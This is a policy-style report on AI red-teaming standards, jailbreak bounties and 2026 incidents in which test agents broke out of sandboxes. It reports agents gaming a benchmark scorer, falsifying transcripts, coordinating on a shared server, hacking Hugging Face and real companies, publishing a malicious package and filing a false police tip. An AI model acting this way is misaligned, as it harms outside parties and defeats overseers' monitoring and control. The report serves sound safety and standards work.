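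In the pilot of its ARIA programme, NIST put the same applications through scripted tests, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users, so it could check whether an application that did well on the script also did well with people. But the tasks were harmless, such as discussing a television series without giving away the plot, so the pilot couldn't measure how a frontier model handles dangerous requests.

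Gray Swan's first large competition against agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, 62,000 successes and $171,800 in prizes. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that nearly 2,000 people took part. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, close to the 3.2% in the later Arena. Comparing the two rates is not a reliable way to measure how much agents improved, because the first competition also allowed attackers to talk to the agent directly and used different models and scenarios. The mix of attempts can distort a comparison even within one event. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) notes that OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated its failure rate.

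### A red-team exercise, step by step

A red-teaming exercise begins with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. Some researchers assume the attacker can only type messages, while others assume the attacker can tamper with training data. This choice can greatly change the result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent reads. The length of the conversation also matters. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested a group of models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two tests.

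The next step is to decide which version of the model to test, in which product and with which safeguards. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers disclose about prompt injection and found no two disclosures alike. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings. In a browser, attackers hijacked it in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In a coding environment, the figures were 7.03% and 2.09%, so adding safeguards reversed which of the two settings was more vulnerable. OpenAI gave one figure for GPT-5.5, a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks in a single setting. Google published no figure for Gemini 3, and Meta tested its protective software rather than a model.

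Even a correct figure can mislead a buyer whose configuration differs from the one tested. The 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and a company that builds on the bare model doesn't get the same safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model sold with different levels of safeguards.

Access varies less than scope, but developers often don't report it. Feffer and colleagues found that most outside red-teamers use the same interface as customers, though developers sometimes give experts a version without safeguards. Arena participants could see which tools the agent had used, but not the full instructions for those tools. A low attack success rate is more reassuring when the attackers had a lot of information.

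The testers' skill is harder to specify, and a few people can determine the outcome. The Dziemian team found five families of attack that worked across several models and scenarios. Four people were each responsible for a different one of these families, so the competition might have missed most of them if those four hadn't entered. Many attempts don't make up for a lack of skill. After 6,000 attempts failed in one test, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

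### Why the effort must be fixed

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent. A team that makes 10 attempts has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of succeeding at least once, while a team that makes 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The first team will probably report that the safeguards held, and the second that it broke them, even though both tested the same model and reported their results honestly.

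Real attempts are not independent, so nobody can safely calculate the result of 100 attempts from the result of one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates for strong attacks on that model.

| Attempts | At least one success, if each has a 1% chance | Opus 4.5, predicted from its single-attempt rate | Opus 4.5, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
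| 1 | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The prediction is fairly good for 10 attempts but badly wrong for 100, probably because some targets fail after a few attempts while others resist almost everything, so extra attempts on the hard ones achieve little. Testers should measure success at several fixed numbers of attempts. Anthropic does this in some settings, while OpenAI's 0.963 is a single score.

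Attempts are also an imperfect unit of effort, since one may take a second and another an afternoon. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, measures effort in money. FAR.AI built a toolkit that combines known jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) and ran it on four models under identical conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks.

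Finding a jailbreak that worked in every field tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. These costs assume an attacker with little expertise. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of such jailbreaks found about tenfold. The costs will also fall as computing gets cheaper, so a standard based on them would need regular adjustment.

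### Scoring, severity and the retest

Testers need a rule for what counts as a successful attack. In most Arena scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. An attack needed a score above 7 to succeed. The researchers chose this threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

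The concealment rule roughly halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate. The model took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the other criteria in only about half of those. Opus 4.5's rate would rise from 0.5% to between 1% and 3% if only the action counted. The overall success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per submission, because participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

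Hackers and developers sometimes disagree about whether an attack succeeded. When a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch in June 2026, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was not real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A scoring rule agreed beforehand would have settled much of the dispute.

Counting successful attacks doesn't distinguish trivial failures from disastrous ones, so testers also need to grade severity. Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in mid-2026, having found no agreed framework. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. They add the scores to get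 a level, which they may raise but not lower.

A severity grade needs a date because the same jailbreak can move down the scale over time. Anthropic gives the example of someone tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. In December 2021 that would have been serious, because no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

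Quartz reported that Anthropic was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The think tank CNAS (2026) would instead have the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks and assess their severity, which would avoid leaving developers to grade their own products' failures.

The last step is to test again after the fix. In September 2026, OpenAI said that for GPT-6 Astra it reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and adds new rounds of automated attacks. Many developers have disclosed less. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises and often found it difficult to tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems.

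A single failed retest is weak evidence that a developer has fixed a weakness. When the Arena's researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed although nobody had fixed anything. Without a fix, an attack that works half the time would still fail a single retest half the time, but it would fail five in a row only about 3% of the time. The tester should also try variations of the attack, since a developer can block one wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

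### AI models as red-teamers

AI models can now do much of the attacking. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models and uses only internally. During training, GPT-Red attacked a group of models. It earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

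OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of the Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. If the human figure comes from the original competition, the comparison favors GPT-Red, because GPT-5.1 entered that event late and received fewer attempts than any other model. Even so, the result weakens one of the competition's conclusions. Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to single-turn attacks, since participants had so much information, but a better attacker evidently could succeed more often in the same scenarios.

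GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another costing over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel a customer's order.

Automated attackers make some parts of red-teaming easier to repeat. A tester can give the same program the same budget for every model and run it again after each update, which is impossible with a crowd of volunteers. But comparing models from different developers requires a program that is available to more than one of them. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, which means nobody else can run it on Claude or Gemini. Gray Swan's attack program, Shade, is closer to a shared tool because it comes from an outside company, and Anthropic used it on Opus 4.8.

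Once a developer trains a model against an attacker, that attacker is no longer an independent test of the model. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% failure rate mainly measures how well the model learned to resist an attacker it was trained against. OpenAI still uses human and outside red-teamers.

### Where the formal standards stand

ISO and IEC are writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. ISO/IEC (2025) published Part 2, an overview, in November 2025, and Part 3, on verification and validation, reached the final-draft stage in 2026. Part 7, on red-teaming, is meant to cover terminology, planning, methods and reporting for all types of AI system. ISO/IEC registered it as a new project on 15 April 2025, at stage 20.00, the start of drafting, and in August 2026 it was still an approved work item with no published text. Part 8, which Singapore proposed, applies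 benchmarks and red-teaming to systems that answer text prompts. ISO/IEC also lists it as an approved work item, with a working-group draft.

Part 8 is supposed to build on Part 7, so a delay to Part 7 could hold up Part 8. Both are technical specifications, which need less agreement than a full international standard. Neither is ready yet for a laboratory to apply or a buyer to name in a contract.

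Industry's own guidance is also incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a brief called *What is Red Teaming?* in October 2023. It has since turned to narrower subjects. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), for example, covers how to judge whether safeguards against cyberattacks are sufficient. Members also share collections of jailbreaks in confidence, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. They can use these to retest their models against attacks that others have found, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

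Organisations that test jailbreaks usually assemble their own collections of attacks, so their results aren't comparable. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has set out a method to address this. It sorts single-message attacks by how they work and puts each in exactly one category. Testers then run the same requests with and without an attack to measure how much the attack weakens the safeguards. The February 2026 release doesn't include a benchmark or cover longer conversations.

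### How much of the method to fix

Feffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that presenting loosely defined red-teaming as the answer to every AI risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. The six exercises they examined had different goals, teams and resources, and the organisers published examples of harmful behaviour from only three. All six found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

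No developer withheld a model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer may fix the problems testers find and then reasonably release the model. The complaint about disclosure is harder to answer. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, such as which version of the model the team tests, what resources the team has and who will see the report.

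Others worry more that a fixed protocol would be too rigid. Microsoft's red team, in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), describes its job as going beyond benchmarks by imitating real attacks on whole systems. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, argues that tests with predefined behaviours and attacks that never adapt create a false sense of security. Zou works with Gray Swan, which sells adaptive testing, but the transfer results support the argument. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* adds that practice already focuses too narrowly on technical flaws in models. A fixed protocol could make that focus harder to change.

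These positions conflict less than they seem to, because most of what Feffer and colleagues want to specify is unrelated to which attacks people try.

| Step | What a standard could fix | What testers should stay free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A written description of the attacker, with a few common cases | Additional attackers and goals |
| Scope | Exact version, product and safeguards | Which further settings to explore |
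| Access | The minimum that testers receive | Requests for more |
| Skill | Disclosure of experience and of any attack programs | Who joins the team |
| Effort | Results at, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts per scenario | How to use each attempt |
| Scoring | The success rule and the denominator | Reporting harms that the rule doesn't cover |
| Severity | A shared, dated scale | Reasons for raising a grade |
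| Retest | Number of repeats and a deadline | New variations on the attack |

A sensible exercise would have two parts. In the first, every team would pursue the same goals with the same budget and scoring, use any attacks it liked, and report its success rate. In the second, each team would look for anything that worried it and describe what it found without calculating a rate. The Arena already resembles the first part, but its participants pursue only harms that the organisers thought of in advance.

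The second part would be the obvious one to cut when time runs short, so a standard should reserve a minimum share of the budget for it. The first part would need a supply of secret scenarios. Gray Swan gives developers the successful attacks on their own models so they can improve the models, and a model trained on those attacks may do well in the old scenarios without being much safer in new ones.

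## The 2026 break-outs from test environments

The harm in Gray Swan's competitions was simulated, but in 2026 AI agents in other tests harmed real companies by breaking into their systems. Some agents escaped from an environment meant to contain them, and others used an internet connection that testers had left open by mistake.

Most of these agents were taking capture-the-flag tests, a common way to measure hacking ability. The tester hides secret data, called the flag, on a target machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. An agent that is good at this is probably also good at finding weaknesses in the test environment.

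### What a sandbox consists of

The agent works on an isolated machine, usually a container or a virtual machine. A container shares the core of its host computer's operating system, while a virtual machine has its own, which generally makes it harder to escape but more expensive to run by the thousand. Network rules determine which other computers the agent can reach. The tester builds simulated targets, such as a fictional company with servers, staff accounts and a few deliberate weaknesses. Logs record the agent's commands, their results and the reasoning the model writes as it works. The tester also needs a way to stop the run, such as a program that monitors the logs and shuts down the machine when the agent does something forbidden.

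Testers want test environments to be realistic. An agent that can break into a toy server may fail against a real company's network, so a crude simulation gives a poor estimate of the danger. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. But realism makes a sandbox harder to seal. For example, programmers constantly download free software packages, so testers often give agents an internal server that supplies copies, and that server is another route through which an agent could escape. Realistic targets also make it harder for an agent to tell when it has left the test environment.

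To measure a model's full hacking ability, developers usually test it without the safeguards that customers get, such as filters that block requests for attack code. The sandbox may then be the only barrier between the model and other people's computers.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The three investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 transcripts.

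From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software using a specified flaw. The benchmark's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all used the same internal package server, and some noticed traces of the others there. On the evening of 8 July, one agent started a message board on the server. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using it, including one that wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning.

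About 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often divided up and passed on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

The agents' main goal was to fool ExploitGym's automatic scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they worked out how to produce valid flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that got its flag by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI never implemented that check, so the simple cheat would have worked. Instead, the agents spent days trying to replace their targets, alter their transcripts or tamper with the scoring. On 11 July this led them to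 Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack.

Activity on the board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July. Many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why, so it isn't clear whether anyone intervened.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, though at least one called it malicious and stayed out. Agents also learned to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts investigators checked, an agent had disguised at least one command as a different one. The falsification was small in scale, but it matters because testers normally assume that a transcript shows the commands the agent ran.

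OpenAI limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, which excluded a later break-in at OpenAI. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), the company said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company released its own 37-page account on 26 August, the same day as the outside account. OpenAI promised tighter safeguards for its research work, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

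### Claude's open internet connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and halted all cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents. On 27 July they notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, and on 30 July they published their account. The two organisations they had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest break-ins dated from April.

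These models did not need to escape, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open, although their instructions said that they had no access. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, stole credentials and got into a database. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In another test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 real targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it realised that the target had nothing to do with the test.

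Claude Mythos 5 went furthest, uploading a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get into more of the company's systems.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it could not abort its task. The July search had missed this run. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is to investigate all four cases. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic found no other case of similar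 severity.

In its September assessment, Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later tested this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the original run and editing the evidence to make the internet look more clearly real. The model mentioned possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies single outputs from the run, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence in ways that let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.

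The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after this kind of experiment. In most reruns it carried on with the attack.

Several more cases became public between August and October. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The same month, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported that Meta had confirmed a case of its own. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

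On 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" (*Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, The Business Times, October 2026).

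| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| First three Claude cases | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip | July | About two months later | 9 October |

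### Which failures a standard could have prevented

The open connection in Anthropic's four cases was the easiest failure to prevent. Before an evaluation starts, a tester can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancel the evaluation if the attempt succeeds. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation beforehand. A standard could include the same check for all testers, since it takes very little work.

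That check would probably not have helped OpenAI, whose agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. One precaution in Anthropic's rules for its partners might have helped. Before the real runs, the model under test tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. But a short rehearsal with one agent could miss what hundreds of agents find together over several days. Keeping the agents apart would have been more dependable. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, and the agents' message board depended on a shared server. Giving each agent its own copy of every service would be expensive with tens of thousands of agents, but a standard could at least require testers to list the services agents share and justify each one.

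Broken tasks contributed to the break-outs at both companies. The agents that started OpenAI's message board had impossible tasks. Anthropic had never tested how its models would behave in a hacking exercise that seemed partly simulated and partly real and couldn't be solved within its limits. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable, but this isn't always practical because it can be hard to work out whether a particular software flaw allows a break-in. A simpler precaution is to give agents a working way to report that a task is impossible and end the run, which the early Opus 4.6 did not have.

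No standard could have ensured that the models took signs that their environment was real seriously. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A standard could require developers to run this kind of simulation and publish the results, although a model might behave differently when the harm is real.

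Clear written limits would have helped with some models. Opus 4.7 went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. Anthropic now tells partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew the attack was out of bounds, so testers can't rely on instructions alone.

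Slow detection was largely preventable. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and break-ins were rare. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first review led to one, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of the runs has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of seeing at least one of those six, and a 10% chance of seeing the single run from January. Monitoring every run as it happens removes this problem, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. However, another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on reasoning that treated the environment as simulated. A simple network alarm avoids that mistake because it doesn't use the model's reasoning, and it can end the run if a supposedly sealed machine connects to an outside address.

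The incidents were disclosed late mostly because they were detected late. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after it identified the first three incidents, but by then the earliest break-ins were about three months old. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident, as deadlines in state laws generally do, would not have shortened the delay before detection.

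### The federal key practices

The main federal guidance on such incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (16 October 2026). NIST's testing centre, by then called CAISSI, wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), Johnson calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test sandboxes.

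Work on AI incidents had begun before the break-outs. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on 14 May, described the problem and traced NIST's task to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. More than 400 people took part in the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

The October guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or security measures. Actions by an agent that an outsider hijacked with hostile instructions do not count, because the agencies treat them as instructed. Uninstructed actions that involve no hacking, such as unauthorised payments or messages to outsiders, do count. Claude's false police tip could therefore qualify, depending on what "significant" means. A near-miss is an event that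 stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one. Anthropic searched its internal evaluations and found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of without compromising anything outside. These cases would probably count as near-misses.

The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare (practices 1 and 2), detect (3 and 4), respond (5 and 6), recover (7) and report (8 to 10).

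| Practice | How it bears on the incidents |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and implement technical controls | Strict network limits would have blocked Anthropic's four cases. Limits on communication between agents could have prevented OpenAI's message board. |
| 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Drills might have sped up the response. A channel for outside reports would not have helped the organisations that noticed nothing. |
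| 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Live monitoring could have saved Anthropic months. |
| 4. Validate and secure monitors | OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor. |
| 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Saved transcripts made the investigations possible, though OpenAI's records missed a small share of the agents' activity. |
| 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The Claude runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, usually long enough for someone to intervene. PyPI's own security system removed the malicious package before Anthropic knew about it. |
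| 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and added controls before restarting. OpenAI's agents got into its research computers six days after activity on the message board died down. |
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Anthropic had trouble reaching one of the first three organisations but later notified everyone affected. |
| 9. Notify government | The practice is voluntary, so without a legal duty the government learns only what developers choose to report. |
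| 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to incidents that nobody had noticed. |

The agencies divide the first practice into ten parts. Testers should give agents only the access they need, discard computing infrastructure after one use, state the limits of the task, and route any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes frequently, and attack their own controls before relying on them. None of the ten parts covers checking that a task is solvable or giving the agent a way to abandon it. This is a serious omission because frustrated agents were involved at both companies.

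The fifth practice is difficult to carry out. Wijk and colleagues had so many long transcripts that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Anthropic had the transcripts of its first three incidents in July but needed several more weeks to recognise how poorly the models had reasoned. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst ones, preferably through independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A rule for early reports should therefore let developers publish preliminary findings, provided they label them as such and correct them later.

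The agencies left severity scores for AI incidents to future work. Until those exist, one company may report an event as an incident while another records a similar one as a near-miss, so their incident counts would not be comparable. No one certifies that a developer follows the practices. A customer could write some of them into a contract, especially the limits on network access, but would still need a way to check compliance. NIST announced on 2 November that its future work would include updating its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

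### Shared testbeds

One specialist team could maintain a secure, shared testbed for many developers and governments, so that each weakness it fixed would be fixed for every user. Existing projects provide parts of this, but none is yet a common facility for testing frontier agents.

NIST's Dioptra is available now. The agency's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop Slides* (2026) describe it as a platform for assessing how trustworthy AI systems are. Its main purpose is not to contain an agent that is trying to escape.

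The UK AI Security Institute's tools are more relevant. Inspect, its free evaluation software first released in 2024, runs tests on many different models, keeps detailed logs, and can put an agent's commands in a container or virtual machine. Organisations that use the same Inspect test and settings can compare their results more easily. But testers still make the decisions that matter most for safety. In the institute's own incident with Mythos 5, the model had internet access because the testers chose to provide it.

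The US Energy Department has secure laboratories and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Its existing AI facilities mostly serve other purposes. The AI testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, for instance, lets scientists try out new kinds of AI chip. The TEST AI Act, which senators introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would direct NIST and the Energy Department to work together on testbeds for evaluating AI systems. The first bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and the second will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

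The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a task force on AI sandbox environments by 1 April 2026. The task force is meant to coordinate environments where staff across the department can experiment with AI, learn to use it and develop new systems. These environments could also host safety tests, but the task force's purpose is not to contain companies' unreleased models.

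A well-run shared facility would probably have prevented Anthropic's four cases, because it would routinely check that internet access was closed. It might have helped less with OpenAI's case, in which agents got through a sealed boundary. But a mistake at a facility used by every major developer could also spread widely. All four Claude cases happened in tests built by the same partner, so a single weak process affected several models over several months, and a similar mistake at a shared facility could affect many more. The unreleased models stored there would also make it a valuable target for thieves.

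Sharing a sandbox design is a better first step than sharing a test facility. NIST or the UK institute could publish a reference version with network access off by default, separate services for each agent and a tested way to stop a run. Developers would install it on their own computers, and outside experts and AI models would keep trying to break it. Developers would have to install security updates promptly, since a flaw in one copy would probably exist in all the others.

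## Bug bounties for AI safeguards

A sandbox helps only during a test. After release, a model's safeguards have to withstand customers who try to get past them. Developers can use bug bounties to find the weak points first, but the usual bounty rules were written for ordinary software.

### Why jailbreaks fit the software model badly

A software bounty usually has four parts. The scope lists the products that hunters may attack and the things they must not do, such as copying customers' data. A severity scale grades each flaw, and a payout table sets the reward for each grade. A disclosure deadline gives the company a fixed time to fix the flaw before the finder may publish it. If someone finds a way to read other people's orders on a shop's website, the shop's engineers can reproduce the attack, fix the code and confirm that the attack no longer works.

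OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional flaws in its software, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic will cut its disclosure deadline for serious bugs to 30 days in 2027 because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

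Jailbreaks are harder to handle than ordinary software flaws. A model's outputs vary, so a prompt that worked for the finder may fail when the company tries it. The developer may have to retrain the model because there is no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining takes time and can make the model refuse more legitimate questions. The same technique may work on several companies' models, so a fix by one company leaves the others' customers exposed. Publishing a jailbreak is also riskier, because instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them, whereas a description of a website flaw does little harm to the site once its owner has repaired it.

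Developers and researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google excludes them from its bounty because it says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are probably right about filters that are separate from the main model, since a company can retrain them without changing the model itself.

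### Anthropic's search for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic first ran an invitation-only bounty for its released models through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for others. In 2024 Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for attacks on safeguards it had not yet released. These safeguards are AI filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which read the user's questions and the model's answers and block those that fall under written categories of forbidden content.

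The prize was for a "universal jailbreak". Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, define this as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field and produces detailed, specific harmful information. They chose this target because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting one at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, so the researchers treat this kind of calculation as an illustration.

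Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing them for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 actively took part. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the reward depended on how many they could get the model to answer. They also had help that a criminal wouldn't get, including a description of the defences and, for most of the programme, one retry after learning which answers had passed. An AI grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would produce. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high.

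The hunters spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports passed all ten questions, and nine passed more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gives, no report passed more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. More than 30 reports passed the easiest question and only four passed the hardest, so a company could make its safeguards look much stronger or weaker by choosing different questions.

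One report seemed to succeed because a programming error let a short piece of text through after the filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifiers, which is fair if the aim is to evaluate a technique. But the distinction wouldn't matter to a criminal, so a bounty meant to protect the public should reward failures anywhere in the system.

The more serious problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product.

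In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline-universal one. Anthropic then raised the top reward to $25,000 for a round on an updated version.

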